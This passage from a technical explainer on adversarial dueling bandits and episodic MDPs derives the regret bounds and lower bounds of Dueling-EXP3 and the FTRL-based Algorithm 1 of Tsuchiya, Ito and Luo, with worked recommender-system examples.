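4. It multiplies the weight of each arm by $e^{\eta \hat B_t}$, using that arm's own estimate, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one.
5. It sets $q_{t+1}(i)$ to $(1-\gamma)$ times the weight of arm $i$, plus $\gamma/K$. Every arm therefore keeps a probability of at least $\gamma/K$.

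The estimate divides by two probabilities because two things have to happen before the learner sees how arm $i$ fares against arm $j$. The Borda score refers to an opponent drawn uniformly, whereas Dueling-EXP3 mostly draws opponents that it already favours, so it has to give a rare opponent more weight. This makes the estimate unbiased:

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat B_t(i)\big]=\sum_{j=1}^K q_t(i)\,q_t(j)\,\frac{p_t(i,j)}{K\,q_t(i)\,q_t(j)}=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K p_t(i,j)=B_t(i).$$

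In the cyclic matrix from the previous section, arm 1 has a Borda score of 0.6. If the algorithm currently draws arms 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then in 2.4% of rounds it draws arm 1 and then arm 3, and arm 1 wins. The estimate for arm 1 is then $1/(3\times0.6\times0.1)\approx5.6$, although no score can exceed 1. In most rounds the estimate is much smaller or zero, and its average over all possible draws and outcomes is exactly 0.6.

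These large values are the reason for the slower rate. As with observed losses, the regret bound depends on the squared estimates weighted by the probability of the arm:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^K q_t(i)\,\hat B_t(i)^2\Big]\ \le\ \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\frac1{q_t(j)}\ \le\ \frac K\gamma .$$

The probability of arm $i$ cancels, just as it did for Zimin and Neu, but the probability of its opponent does not. If the algorithm settled on one arm and almost stopped showing the others, the bound would blow up. The uniform share $\gamma$ prevents this, at a cost of up to $\gamma$ per round for showing arms that the algorithm would otherwise avoid. The total regret is then at most

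$$\gamma T+\frac{\log K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta KT}{\gamma}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the estimates steadier but wastes more rounds. Saha and colleagues choose $\gamma=\sqrt{\eta K}$ and $\eta=(\log K/(T\sqrt K))^{2/3}$, which makes all three terms equal to $(K\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so the regret is at most three times this amount. Their theorem has a factor of 6 because its scores leave out an arm's duel with itself, which can double the differences between arms. They also give a variant that adds a small bonus to the estimates of rarely drawn arms and achieves the same rate with high probability instead of only on average.

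With ten arms and a million rounds, $\gamma$ is about 0.028. Each of the three terms is about 28,500, and the bound is about 85,000.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Saha and colleagues proved that every algorithm must have regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ on some problem, so this rate is not just a flaw of Dueling-EXP3. Their proof uses a preference matrix in which half the arms are good and half are bad. Arms in the same group tie, and a good arm beats a bad one with probability 0.9, except that one good arm beats the bad arms slightly more often. The table shows the four-arm case in the form Tsuchiya and colleagues use, where this arm beats each bad arm with probability $0.9+2\varepsilon$.

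| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 (good, special) | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.9+2\varepsilon$ | $0.9+2\varepsilon$ | $0.7+\varepsilon$ |
| Arm 2 (good) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Arm 3 (bad) | $0.1-2\varepsilon$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.3-\varepsilon/2$ |
| Arm 4 (bad) | $0.1-2\varepsilon$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $0.3-\varepsilon/2$ |

Suppose the learner knows everything about this matrix except which good arm is special, so it can immediately tell the good arms from the bad ones. Duels between two good arms are even whether or not one of them is special, so they don't help identify the special arm. The learner has to pit good arms against bad ones instead. Each such duel has a regret of about 0.2, because the bad arm's score is about 0.4 below the best and the loss averages the two arms. In an MDP, the pair can also lead to worse states,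 which increases the regret further.

A duel between a good arm and a bad one gives information about that good arm only. With $K/2$ candidates and about $1/\varepsilon^2$ duels for each, the search takes on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ duels at a constant cost each. If the learner skips the search and shows an ordinary good arm, it loses $\varepsilon$ per round, or $\varepsilon T$ in total. Whatever the learner does, its regret is at least of order

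$$\min\{\varepsilon T,\;K/\varepsilon^2\}.$$

The adversary picks the $\varepsilon$ that maximizes regret. This is $\varepsilon=(K/T)^{1/3}$, where both terms equal $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. In an ordinary bandit, the search would add only $K/\varepsilon$ to the regret, since each trial of an arm that is worse by $\varepsilon$ adds only $\varepsilon$. Both problems need the same number of trials, so the difference between $\sqrt{KT}$ and $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ comes entirely from the regret per trial.

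With $K=10$ and $T=10^6$, the critical $\varepsilon$ is about 0.022, so the special arm beats bad arms about 94% of the time instead of 90%. Ignoring constants, the regret is about 21,500, compared with about 3,200 for $\sqrt{KT}$. The ratio of the two rates, $(T/K)^{1/6}$, grows slowly. It is nearly 7 here, and reaching 10 would take ten times as many rounds. The difference matters more for reducing average regret per round, since halving it takes four times as many rounds if regret grows like $\sqrt T$ and eight times as many if regret grows like $T^{2/3}$.

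These figures compare growth rates and do not predict actual regret. For ten arms and a million rounds, the lower bound is only a couple of hundred because the constants in its proof are so small, while the upper bound for Dueling-EXP3 is about 85,000. The bounds show how regret grows with $K$ and $T$, up to logarithmic factors, but only loosely constrain its value.

The informal argument doesn't rule out a learner that combines searching with ordinary play. To rule this out, Saha and colleagues compare the special matrix with a base matrix in which no good arm is special. If the learner shows bad arms more than $\varepsilon T$ times, its regret is already of order $\varepsilon T$. If it shows them less often, the average candidate takes part in only about $\varepsilon T/K$ informative duels, each of which provides information of order $\varepsilon^2$. When $T$ is at most a small multiple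 of $K/\varepsilon^3$, this is too little information to change the learner's behaviour much, so it shows the special arm against itself hardly more often than if that arm were ordinary. It therefore misses the special arm in a constant fraction of the rounds. For larger $T$, the learner's regret is at least what it had built up when $T$ reached that limit, because regret can't shrink as rounds are added.

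The construction needs at least three arms. With two arms, the only informative duel is between them, and when they are nearly equal, playing both adds very little regret. Saha and colleagues note that the regret for two arms whose scores differ by a fixed $\Delta$ is of order $1/\Delta$ (ignoring a logarithmic factor), as in an ordinary bandit. The extra regret appears when comparisons with a poor third arm determine which of the other two is better.

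### A clear favourite

The worst case has a gap $\varepsilon$ that shrinks as $T$ grows, and a recommender may be luckier. Saha and colleagues also consider preferences that change over time but always leave one arm ahead: after every round, its average score so far exceeds that of any other arm by at least $\Delta$. The learner doesn't know $\Delta$. Their algorithm compares random pairs of different arms until the confidence interval for one arm's average score lies entirely above all the others, and from then on it shows only that arm. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its regret is at most

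$$64\,\frac{K}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2KT}{\delta}.$$

They prove a lower bound on regret of order $K/\Delta^2$, once $T$ is large enough for the search to be worthwhile. The rate for an ordinary bandit with fixed preferences is $K/\Delta$. With ten arms and a gap of 0.05, the two rates are 4,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. As before, the difference arises because both problems require about $K/\Delta^2$ trials, but in the bandit a trial of a nearly optimal arm adds little regret.

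Many bandit algorithms save effort by dropping arms as soon as they are clearly beaten. Saha and colleagues point out that this doesn't help here, because the remaining arms still have to be compared with the beaten ones.

The result is weaker in practice than it looks. With ten arms, a gap of 0.05, a million rounds and $\delta=0.01$, the upper bound is about 5.5 million, which is more than the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. The condition on the preferences is also demanding because it must hold from the first round on. The favourite has to lead in the first round and can never fall behind on average.

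### Missing information or the adversary?

The two-group matrix stays the same in every round. The adversary only chooses it before learning starts, so a stable population of users whose preferences happened to match it would produce the same slower rate. Changing preferences are therefore not the cause of that rate. When the learner observes its losses, the rate is still $\sqrt{KT}$ even if an adversary changes them constantly.

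| Worst-case regret, up to logarithms | Preferences or losses never change | An oblivious adversary changes them |
|---|---|---|
| Learner sees its losses | $\sqrt{KT}$ | $\sqrt{KT}$ |
| Learner sees only duels, with Borda losses | $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |

Extra knowledge about the arms doesn't restore the faster rate either. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the learner knows $d$ features of every pair of arms and that the win probabilities depend on these features through $d$ unknown numbers, the same for every pair. Its lower bound is of order $d^{2/3}T^{2/3}$ even when the preferences are fixed, and the proof again uses a matrix of good and bad arms.

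With fixed preferences, a much simpler learner than Dueling-EXP3 also has regret that grows like $T^{2/3}$. It compares random pairs for $N$ rounds and then commits to the arm that looks best. The trial period adds regret of order $N$. Each score estimate then has an error of about $\sqrt{K/N}$, so the remaining rounds add up to $T\sqrt{K/N}$. These two terms are equal at $N=K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which is about 21,500 rounds out of a million when $K=10$. Wu and colleagues use this kind of method for fixed preferences. It would fail against an adversary, because preferences could reverse just after the learner committed, so for that case they use an EXP3-type algorithm, whose regret also grows like $T^{2/3}$.

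Duels can give the learner enough information, but the informative ones require it to show users something bad. Wu and colleagues show this by considering what would happen if only the first arm in each pair contributed to the regret. The learner could then draw the second arm uniformly at random, and the outcome of the duel would be a noisy but unbiased estimate of the first arm's Borda score. Any good bandit algorithm could use these estimates to achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$. When both arms count, the random arm adds too much regret for this method to work. In the two-group problem, a random opponent has an average score of 0.5, against about 0.7 for a good arm, which adds 0.1 to the regret per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds.

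### When duels between good arms are enough

The learner can avoid this disadvantage if arms have hidden values. *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot, 2015) studies a setting where an adversary assigns each arm $i$ a value $x_i(t)$ between 0 and 1 in every round. The learner chooses two arms, earns the average of their values and, in the version the paper analyses, sees the difference between them. If values can only be 0 or 1, the difference amounts to a win, a tie or a loss.

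Their algorithm, REX3, also draws two arms independently and mixes in some uniform exploration. After a duel it raises the weight of the winner and lowers that of the loser, in proportion to the difference and in inverse proportion to the probability of drawing each arm. If $q_t$ again denotes the drawing probabilities, the expected update for arm $i$ is proportional to

$$x_i(t)-\sum_{a=1}^K q_t(a)\,x_a(t).$$

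This compares arm $i$ with the algorithm's current mixture of arms. The sum is the same for every $i$, so it does not affect how the arms rank. The algorithm can therefore duel the arms it currently favours against one another without correcting for how rarely it draws bad ones. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log K}$, and Gajane and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$.

The two-group matrix could not arise from such values. If two good arms tie, they have the same value, so they must do equally well against any bad arm. An arm that did better against bad arms would also beat the other good arms, and the learner could discover this from duels between good arms, which add almost no regret.

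Saha and colleagues stress that Gajane and colleagues change two things at once by assuming that arms have values and revealing the size of the difference between them. The learner does not need to see the size if arm $i$ beats arm $j$ with probability $(1+x_i-x_j)/2$. If it records a win as $+1$ and a loss as $-1$, the recorded value averages to $x_i-x_j$, so a single bit gives a noisy estimate of the difference. The Borda score is then $1/2$ plus half of the arm's lead over the average value, so Borda regret is half the regret in values and can also be kept to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms. When the relation between values and win probabilities is curved, as in the Bradley–Terry model, a win or loss no longer averages to the difference. In 2020 Saha and colleagues listed as an open question whether a learner that sees only winners can reach $\sqrt{KT}$ regret when an adversary changes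 the values in such models.

Borda scores therefore allow the faster rate, and so do some preferences that no values explain, if the learner pursues a different goal. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes an algorithm by Balsubramani and colleagues for fixed preferences with a unique von Neumann winner. Its regret grows like $\sqrt{sT}$, where $s$ is the number of arms in the winning lottery, plus a term that depends on the matrix but not on $T$. As in the work of Dudík and colleagues, the duels themselves determine the regret. In the two-group matrix, no arm beats a good arm more than half the time, so any pair of good arms has zero regret and the learner has no reason to look for the special arm.

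The special arm is better only at beating items that a competent recommender would never show, so, as with the T-shirt designs, the search is worthwhile only if beating those items matters.

The same $T^{2/3}$ rate appears in other problems where gathering information conflicts with playing well. Gajane and colleagues treat dueling bandits as a case of partial monitoring, a framework in which the learner incurs a loss but sees only some signal related to it. When a partial monitoring game has finitely many actions and outcomes, its worst-case regret is either zero or of order $\sqrt T$, $T^{2/3}$ or $T$, up to logarithmic factors. The rate is $T^{2/3}$ when the learner can compare two good actions only by sometimes taking a worse one. Bandits with "weakly observable" feedback graphs also have this rate. A feedback graph lists the actions whose losses the learner sees after each choice, and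 in the weakly observable case the learner can learn about some action only by taking others.

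## How can a learner reach a good policy when it knows the transitions?

Dueling-EXP3 works well when there is only one state. In an MDP, the pair also affects which state comes next, so the learner has to weigh a pair's loss against where the pair leads. Algorithm 1 of the October 2026 revision by Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo does this for a learner that knows the transition probabilities. Its expected regret is at most of order

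$$(H^3SK\log(SK))^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

It chooses occupancy measures, as Zimin and Neu do, and learns about losses by occasionally comparing two arms picked at random.

### Follow the regularized leader

A policy's expected loss is linear in its occupancy measure. If $q_t$ is the learner's occupancy measure in episode $t$ and $q^*$ is that of the best policy in hindsight, then

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s,a}\big(q_t(s,a)-q^*(s,a)\big)\,\ell_t(s,a).$$

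So in each episode the learner picks a point from $\Omega$, the set of all occupancy measures. *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition* (Jin and Luo, 2020) describes $\Omega$ as a polytope, a convex set with flat sides. Its constraints include the flow equations, which require the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there. A learner that knows $P$ can write these equations down before the first episode.

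An adversary can easily exploit the simplest strategy, which is to follow the leader by playing whichever policy has the lowest total loss so far. Suppose two policies have losses of 0.5 and 0 in the first episode, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, and so on in alternation. From the second episode on, the policy with the lower total always incurs the loss of 1, so the learner loses 1 per episode. Playing either policy throughout would lose about half that on average.

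Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) avoids such abrupt switches by adding a penalty for committing to a few actions. Let $\hat L_{t-1}(s,a)$ be the sum of the estimated losses of action $a$ in state $s$ over the first $t-1$ episodes. With entropy as the regularizer, FTRL chooses

$$q_t=\arg\min_{q}\Big\{\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\,\hat L_{t-1}(s,a)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(q)\Big\},\qquad \mathrm{Ent}(q)=\sum_{s,a}q(s,a)\log\frac1{q(s,a)}.$$

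Entropy is high when $q$ spreads its probability over many states and actions. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the entropy term dominates for a long time, so the policy changes slowly. With one state and no further constraints, the solution is EXP3's exponential weighting, which makes the probability of each action proportional to $e^{-\eta \hat L_{t-1}(a)}$. With several states, the flow equations link the layers, so if every pair shown to a bored visitor has a high estimated loss, FTRL also lowers the probability of showing arm 1 on the first screen.

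This link has an effect even in the first episode, when the learner has no data and FTRL simply maximises entropy. For the recommender with three items and two screens, choosing every pair with equal probability on the first screen leads to "bored" with probability 5/9, or 0.556. The occupancy measure with the highest entropy leads there with probability 0.528, because it shows arm 1 slightly less often, which splits visitors more evenly between the two states.

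Zimin and Neu's method is also FTRL with entropy, as Jin and Luo point out, but other regularizers can be used. When the learner sees its losses, Jin and Luo combine several regularizers to get regret of order $\sqrt T$ against an adversary and only $\log T$ if the losses come from a fixed distribution with a unique best action in each state. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) uses a log-barrier, which penalises probabilities close to zero more heavily than entropy does. All these methods solve an optimisation problem over occupancy measures in every episode. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) notes that this can be computationally demanding.

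### Why independent draws fail

FTRL needs loss estimates, and the estimate in Dueling-EXP3 relies on drawing the two arms independently. In an MDP, there may be good reason to use a policy that does not draw its two choices independently.

A policy might show (1,1) half the time and (2,2) the other half. A learner that instead drew each arm independently with probability 1/2 would also show (1,2) and (2,1), each a quarter of the time. In a dueling bandit, this doesn't change the expected loss, because a pair's loss is the average of its two arms' losses and each arm appears as often as before. In the recommender, however, any pair that contains arm 1 makes the visitor bored, so independent draws would bore visitors three quarters of the time instead of half.

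With the preferences from the first version of the example, the expected loss on the first screen is 0.475 for both the original policy and independent draws. If the second screen always shows (2,2), the expected loss over the whole session is 0.825 for the original policy and 0.90 with independent draws. With independent draws, the learner would estimate losses correctly but follow a different policy from the one FTRL chose.

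Allowing only policies that draw the arms independently would also make the set of occupancy measures non-convex, and the standard analysis of FTRL requires a convex set. For example, "always show (1,1)" and "always show (2,2)" both draw the arms independently, but a half-and-half mixture of them does not.

The half-and-half policy also gives the learner no information, since it only compares an arm with itself. The learner needs another source of informative comparisons, without disrupting the visit probabilities that FTRL computes.

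### A minimum probability for every pair

Algorithm 1 builds the exploration into the set from which FTRL chooses. For a number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, it restricts the learner to

$$\Omega_\rho=\Big\{q\in\Omega:\ q(s,a)\ge\frac{\rho}{A}\,q(s)\ \text{ for every state } s \text{ and pair } a\Big\}.$$

In each state it visits, the learner must show each of the $A=K^2$ pairs with probability at least $\rho/A$. These extra conditions are linear because $q(s)$ is the sum of $q(s,a)$ over all pairs, so $\Omega_\rho$ is still a convex polytope.

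Every policy $\pi_t$ from this set contains a uniform part, which the learner can separate from the rest:

$$\pi_t(a\mid s)=\rho\cdot\frac1A+(1-\rho)\,\bar\pi_t(a\mid s),\qquad \bar\pi_t(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)-\rho/A}{1-\rho}.$$

The residual policy $\bar\pi_t$ is a valid policy because the minimum probability keeps its probabilities from going negative. At each state, with probability $\rho$, the learner makes a uniform comparison, meaning that it draws the pair uniformly from all $K^2$ pairs. Otherwise it draws the pair from $\bar\pi_t$.

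With $K=3$ and $\rho=0.1$, each pair has a probability of at least 1/90. The policy in $\Omega_\rho$ closest to the ideal half-and-half policy shows (1,1) and (2,2) with probability about 0.461 each and every other pair with probability 1/90. Its residual policy shows (1,1) half the time and (2,2) half the time. Under it, visitors become bored with probability 0.506, compared with 0.5 under the ideal policy and 0.75 under independent draws. The learner draws the two arms independently only when it makes a uniform comparison, which is one screen in ten, and it uses only those screens for estimation.

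The full algorithm repeats the following steps in each episode.

1. It computes $q_t$ by running FTRL over $\Omega_\rho$ with the estimated losses so far.
2. It derives the policy $\pi_t(a\mid s)=q_t(s,a)/q_t(s)$ and the residual policy $\bar\pi_t$.
3. At each state it reaches, it makes a uniform comparison with probability $\rho$ and otherwise follows $\bar\pi_t$. It sees which arm won, and the environment moves to the next state.
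4. At the end of the episode, it estimates losses for the states where it made a uniform comparison and sets the estimates for all other states to zero.
5. It adds these estimates to the running totals.

The coin toss doesn't change the overall probability of any pair, so the episode follows $\pi_t$ exactly and visits each state with probability $q_t(s)$. If the learner instead ran FTRL over all of $\Omega$ and then mixed in uniform comparisons, these would sometimes lead to other states, and the actual visit probabilities would differ from those FTRL computed. Restricting the set first keeps these probabilities the same, which simplifies the regret analysis.

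### Estimating losses from a single result

Suppose the learner makes a uniform comparison at state $s$, the first arm of the pair is $i$, and $o$ is 1 if that arm wins and 0 if it loses. The learner estimates the loss of arm $i$ as

$$\hat c_t(s,i)=\frac{K\,(1-o)}{\rho\,q_t(s)}$$

and sets the estimate for every other arm to zero. If the episode doesn't visit $s$, or the learner follows the residual policy there, all the estimates for $s$ are zero. The estimated loss of a pair is the average over its two arms:

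$$\hat\ell_t(s,(i,j))=\frac{\hat c_t(s,i)+\hat c_t(s,j)}2.$$

To see that this is unbiased, consider how often arm $i$ gets a non-zero estimate. The episode visits $s$ with probability $q_t(s)$, and the learner then makes a uniform comparison with probability $\rho$. The pair is $(i,j)$ with probability $1/K^2$ for each opponent $j$, and arm $i$ loses to $j$ with probability $1-p_t(s,i,j)$. Therefore

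$$\mathbb E\big[\hat c_t(s,i)\big]=\rho\,q_t(s)\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac1{K^2}\,\big(1-p_t(s,i,j)\big)\,\frac{K}{\rho\,q_t(s)}=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\big(1-p_t(s,i,j)\big)=1-B_t(s,i).$$

The average for arms $i$ and $j$ is the pair's Borda loss, which is one minus their mean Borda score. The learner can calculate $q_t(s)$ because it knows the transitions.

Saha and colleagues' algorithm for preferences with a clear favourite already uses nearly the same estimate, without states, by multiplying the first arm's result by $K$. The factor $1/(\rho\,q_t(s))$ adapts this estimate to an MDP by correcting for episodes that miss the state or make no uniform comparison there.

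Suppose the recommender has $\rho=0.1$ and reaches a certain state with probability 0.2, so it makes a uniform comparison there in one session out of fifty. If it draws the pair (2,3) in one of those sessions and arm 2 loses, the estimate for arm 2 is $3/(0.1\times0.2)=150$.

| Pairs | Estimated loss at this state |
|---|---|
| (2,2) | 150 |
| (1,2), (2,1), (2,3), (3,2) | 75 |
| (1,1), (1,3), (3,1), (3,3) | 0 |

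If arm 2 had won, all nine estimates would be zero. One result affects every pair that contains arm 2, including pairs the learner didn't show. It doesn't affect the estimate for arm 3, even though arm 3 was in the duel, because the estimate uses only the first arm.

The true loss of (2,2) can't exceed 5/6 with three arms, so an estimate of 150 is far too high. But if arm 2 has a Borda score of 0.467, as in the cyclic matrix, the learner gets this estimate in only about one session out of 280 and an estimate of zero in the rest. The average estimate is 0.533, which is the true loss.

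### Why such large estimates are tolerable

An unbiased estimate could still be useless if a single extreme value ruined the policy for a long time. With $\rho=0.1$, a suitable learning rate for the recommender is about 0.0044. In a problem with one state, an estimated loss of 150 would then multiply the weight of (2,2) by $e^{-0.67}$, or about 0.51, which is a big change for one click but not a disastrous one. The estimates are larger in states that the learner reaches less often, and they have no upper bound because $q_t(s)$ can be arbitrarily small.

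The analysis copes with this because the estimates are never negative. The cost of FTRL's moves depends on how far $e^{-x}$ is from the straight line $1-x$, where $x=\eta\,\hat\ell_t(s,a)$, and

$$e^{-x}\le 1-x+\frac{x^2}2\qquad\text{for every } x\ge0.$$

This holds however large $x$ is. A huge loss can at worst reduce an action's weight to almost zero, but a huge gain would multiply the weight by $e^{x}$, and one lucky comparison could make the learner commit to that action. Dueling-EXP3 works with gains, so Saha and colleagues have to keep $\eta$ times each estimate below 1, which they do by making the exploration rate $\gamma$ at least $\sqrt{\eta K}$. No fixed exploration rate would guarantee this bound in an MDP where some states are almost unreachable. Algorithm 1 avoids the need for the bound by recording defeats, $1-o$, instead of victories, $o$, although the two contain the same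 information.

Large estimates still add to the regret through $x^2$, but the bound weights each square by the probability of the state and action, which is small where the estimates are largest.

### Where the regret comes from

The best policy in hindsight, $\pi^*$, usually lies outside $\Omega_\rho$ because it shows one pair in each state and never explores. The proof therefore first compares the learner with a version of $\pi^*$ that makes uniform comparisons with probability $\rho$, then accounts for the difference between this version and $\pi^*$.

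**Loss from exploring.** An episode under the modified policy contains a uniform comparison with probability at most $\rho H$. Until the first such comparison, the policy behaves identically to $\pi^*$. After that, it may reach worse states, but it loses at most $H$ more than $\pi^*$ by the end of the episode. The total extra loss over $T$ episodes is therefore at most $\rho H^2T$.

One factor of $H$ counts the opportunities to explore, and the other allows for the consequences of exploring. In the recommender, all the extra loss from exploring on the first screen can come from these consequences. With the original preferences, the best policy shows (2,2) on the first screen and loses 0.55 there, while a uniformly drawn pair loses only 0.5 on average. But the random pair makes the visitor bored five times in nine, which adds about 0.17 to the expected loss on the second screen. Over both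 screens, exploring adds about $0.42\rho$ to the expected loss per session, well below the bound of $\rho H^2=4\rho$.

**The cost of starting without a preference.** Let $u$ be the occupancy measure of the modified policy. The standard analysis of FTRL gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{s,a}\big(q_t(s,a)-u(s,a)\big)\hat\ell_t(s,a)\ \le\ \frac{H\log(SA)}{\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{s,a}q_t(s,a)\,\hat\ell_t(s,a)^2.$$

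The first term on the right comes from the entropy penalty. Each layer's probabilities sum to one over at most $SA$ state-action pairs, so the entropy is at most $\log(SA)$ per layer and $H\log(SA)$ over all $H$ layers. A smaller $\eta$ increases this term because the learner takes longer to move away from its initial policy.

The left-hand side uses estimated losses instead of true ones, but it has the same expectation as the regret because $q_t$ depends only on earlier episodes and each estimate is unbiased given those episodes. This step also needs an oblivious adversary, so that $u$ doesn't depend on the learner's random choices.

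**The cost of noisy estimates.** What remains is the sum of squares. Arm $i$ is the first arm in a uniform comparison at $s$ with probability $\rho\,q_t(s)/K$. When it loses, the squared estimate is $K^2/(\rho\,q_t(s))^2$, so

$$\mathbb E\big[\hat c_t(s,i)^2\big]\le\frac{\rho\,q_t(s)}{K}\cdot\frac{K^2}{\rho^2q_t(s)^2}=\frac{K}{\rho\,q_t(s)}.$$

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the same bound holds for every pair. Weighting by the occupancy measure and adding up gives

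$$\sum_{s,a}q_t(s,a)\,\frac{K}{\rho\,q_t(s)}=\sum_s q_t(s)\,\frac{K}{\rho\,q_t(s)}=\frac{SK}{\rho}.$$

The visit probability cancels, so a state that the learner reaches once in a million episodes adds no more to the bound than the starting state. Its estimates are very large, but it has very little weight. With observed losses, the probability of the action also cancels, which leaves $SA$. Here, the learner makes uniform comparisons with a fixed probability $\rho$, which doesn't cancel. However, the sum contains $K$ instead of $A=K^2$, because each result gives information about an arm that applies to every pair containing it.

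Adding the three costs gives the bound

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T]\ \le\ \underbrace{\frac{H\log(SA)}{\eta}}_{\text{slow start}}+\underbrace{\frac{\eta\,SKT}{2\rho}}_{\text{noisy estimates}}+\underbrace{\rho H^2T}_{\text{exploration}}.$$

With observed losses, only the learning rate needs tuning. Here the learner also has to choose $\rho$, and more exploration reduces the noise but costs more in itself. Suitable choices are

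$$\eta=\Big(\frac{\log^2(SA)}{SKT^2}\Big)^{1/3},\qquad \rho=\frac1H\Big(\frac{SK\log(SA)}{T}\Big)^{1/3},$$

provided that $T$ is large enough for $\rho$ to be at most 1. The slow start and the exploration then each cost $H(SK\log(SA))^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and the noisy estimates cost half as much, so

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_T]\le\frac52\,\big(H^3SK\log(SA)\big)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

Since $\log(SA)$ is at most $2\log(SK)$, this is the rate given at the start. With one state and one step, it reduces to $(K\log K)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the rate of Dueling-EXP3.

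The algorithm doesn't use the results of comparisons that the residual policy makes, although it could, because every pair has a positive probability at every state. Dividing a result by $K\,q_t(s,(i,j))$, where $(i,j)$ is the pair shown, also gives an unbiased estimate for arm $i$, and the variance is never higher than with uniform comparisons alone. But this doesn't improve the worst-case bound. Once a learner has settled on one pair, it shows each of the others with the minimum probability $\rho/A$, so the extra results come almost entirely from duels it has already seen many times.

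### How many episodes does this take?

Suppose a larger recommender has ten items, five screens per session and 50 states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per session is

$$\frac{(H^3SK)^{1/3}}{T^{1/3}}=\frac{(125\times50\times10)^{1/3}}{T^{1/3}}\approx\frac{39.7}{T^{1/3}}.$$

The average regret is about 0.40 after a million sessions and 0.04 after a billion, out of a maximum loss of 5. It falls tenfold when the number of sessions rises a thousandfold.

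The full bound, which includes the factor of $5/2$ and the logarithm, is about five times as large. After a million sessions it is 2.03 per session, which is a very weak guarantee. A recommender that always shows random pairs loses 2.5 per session on average. No policy can lose less than 0.25 per session, because with ten arms the Borda loss is at least 0.05 per screen, so the random recommender's regret is at most 2.25 per session. The bound for Algorithm 1 falls below this only after about 730,000 sessions, and it reaches 0.20 by a billion sessions. The algorithm may do much better than its bound on ordinary preferences, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

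With a million sessions, the recommended exploration rate is about 0.032. The recommender therefore makes one uniform comparison about every six sessions and discards the results of about 97% of its comparisons. With a billion sessions, it makes one uniform comparison about every sixty sessions. Setting $\eta$ and $\rho$ requires a rough estimate of the number of sessions in advance, since both depend on $T$.

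The average regret and the largest possible loss both grow in proportion to $H$, so longer sessions don't make the problem harder in relative terms if the number of states stays the same. In practice, the number of states usually grows with session length, because the layered form treats the same situation on different screens as different states. Ten times as many states require ten times as many sessions for the same average regret, again ignoring logarithms.

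### The 2025 version

The first version of the algorithm, from 2025, kept exploration and ordinary play in separate episodes. With probability $1-\gamma$, the learner followed the policy that FTRL chose from all of $\Omega$ and didn't use the results. With probability $\gamma$, it explored by picking one of the $S$ states uniformly at random and following the policy most likely to reach it. If it reached that state, it compared a uniformly drawn pair there and used only that comparison to estimate losses. It could then do anything for the rest of the episode.

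Tsuchiya and colleagues designed it this way because, they argued, a naive use of FTRL would leave a small visit probability in the denominator of the regret bound, where it could make the bound arbitrarily large. By heading for the target state $s$ as directly as possible, the learner replaces its own probability of visiting $s$ with $r(s)$, the highest probability that any policy can achieve. The ratio $q_t(s)/r(s)$ is therefore at most 1, and the denominator drops out of the bound.

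But the random choice of target had its own cost. Each state was the target in only one exploration episode out of $S$, so the estimates needed an extra factor of $S$, and the sum of squares grew from $SK/\rho$ to $S^2K/\gamma$. The bound was

$$\frac{H\log(SA)}{\eta}+\frac{\eta\,S^2KT}{2\gamma}+\gamma HT,$$

which tuning turns into order $(H^2S^2K\log(SK))^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. The dependence on the number of states was therefore $S^{2/3}$ instead of $S^{1/3}$.

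| Average regret per session ($H=5$, $S=50$, $K=10$) | $T=10^6$ | $T=10^9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 algorithm, rate only | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| Algorithm with the restricted set, rate only | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Algorithm with the restricted set, full bound | 2.03 | 0.20 |

The ratio of the two rates is $(S/H)^{1/3}$. The average regret falls as $T^{-1/3}$, so the older algorithm needs about $S/H$ times as many episodes to reach the same level, which is ten times as many in this example.

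The newer algorithm improves on the older one by changing where comparisons take place. The older algorithm targeted a remote state as often as the first screen, which every visitor sees. The newer one compares arms wherever its current policy takes it, so it gathers most of its data in the states that matter most to that policy's loss. It has little data on rarely visited states, but this does not increase the bound because the visit probabilities cancel. The improvement does not come from reducing the loss per comparison. An exploration episode in the 2025 version adds at most $H$ to the loss and provides at most one useful comparison. With the restricted set, each uniform comparison may divert the rest of the episode and so also add up to $H$.

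## How much worse is it when the compared pair changes the next state?

In the worst case, regret is larger by a factor of about $H^{1/3}$. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, the October 2026 revision of their paper, proved that the minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee, is of order

$$\min\big\{HT,\;(H^3SK)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\big\}$$

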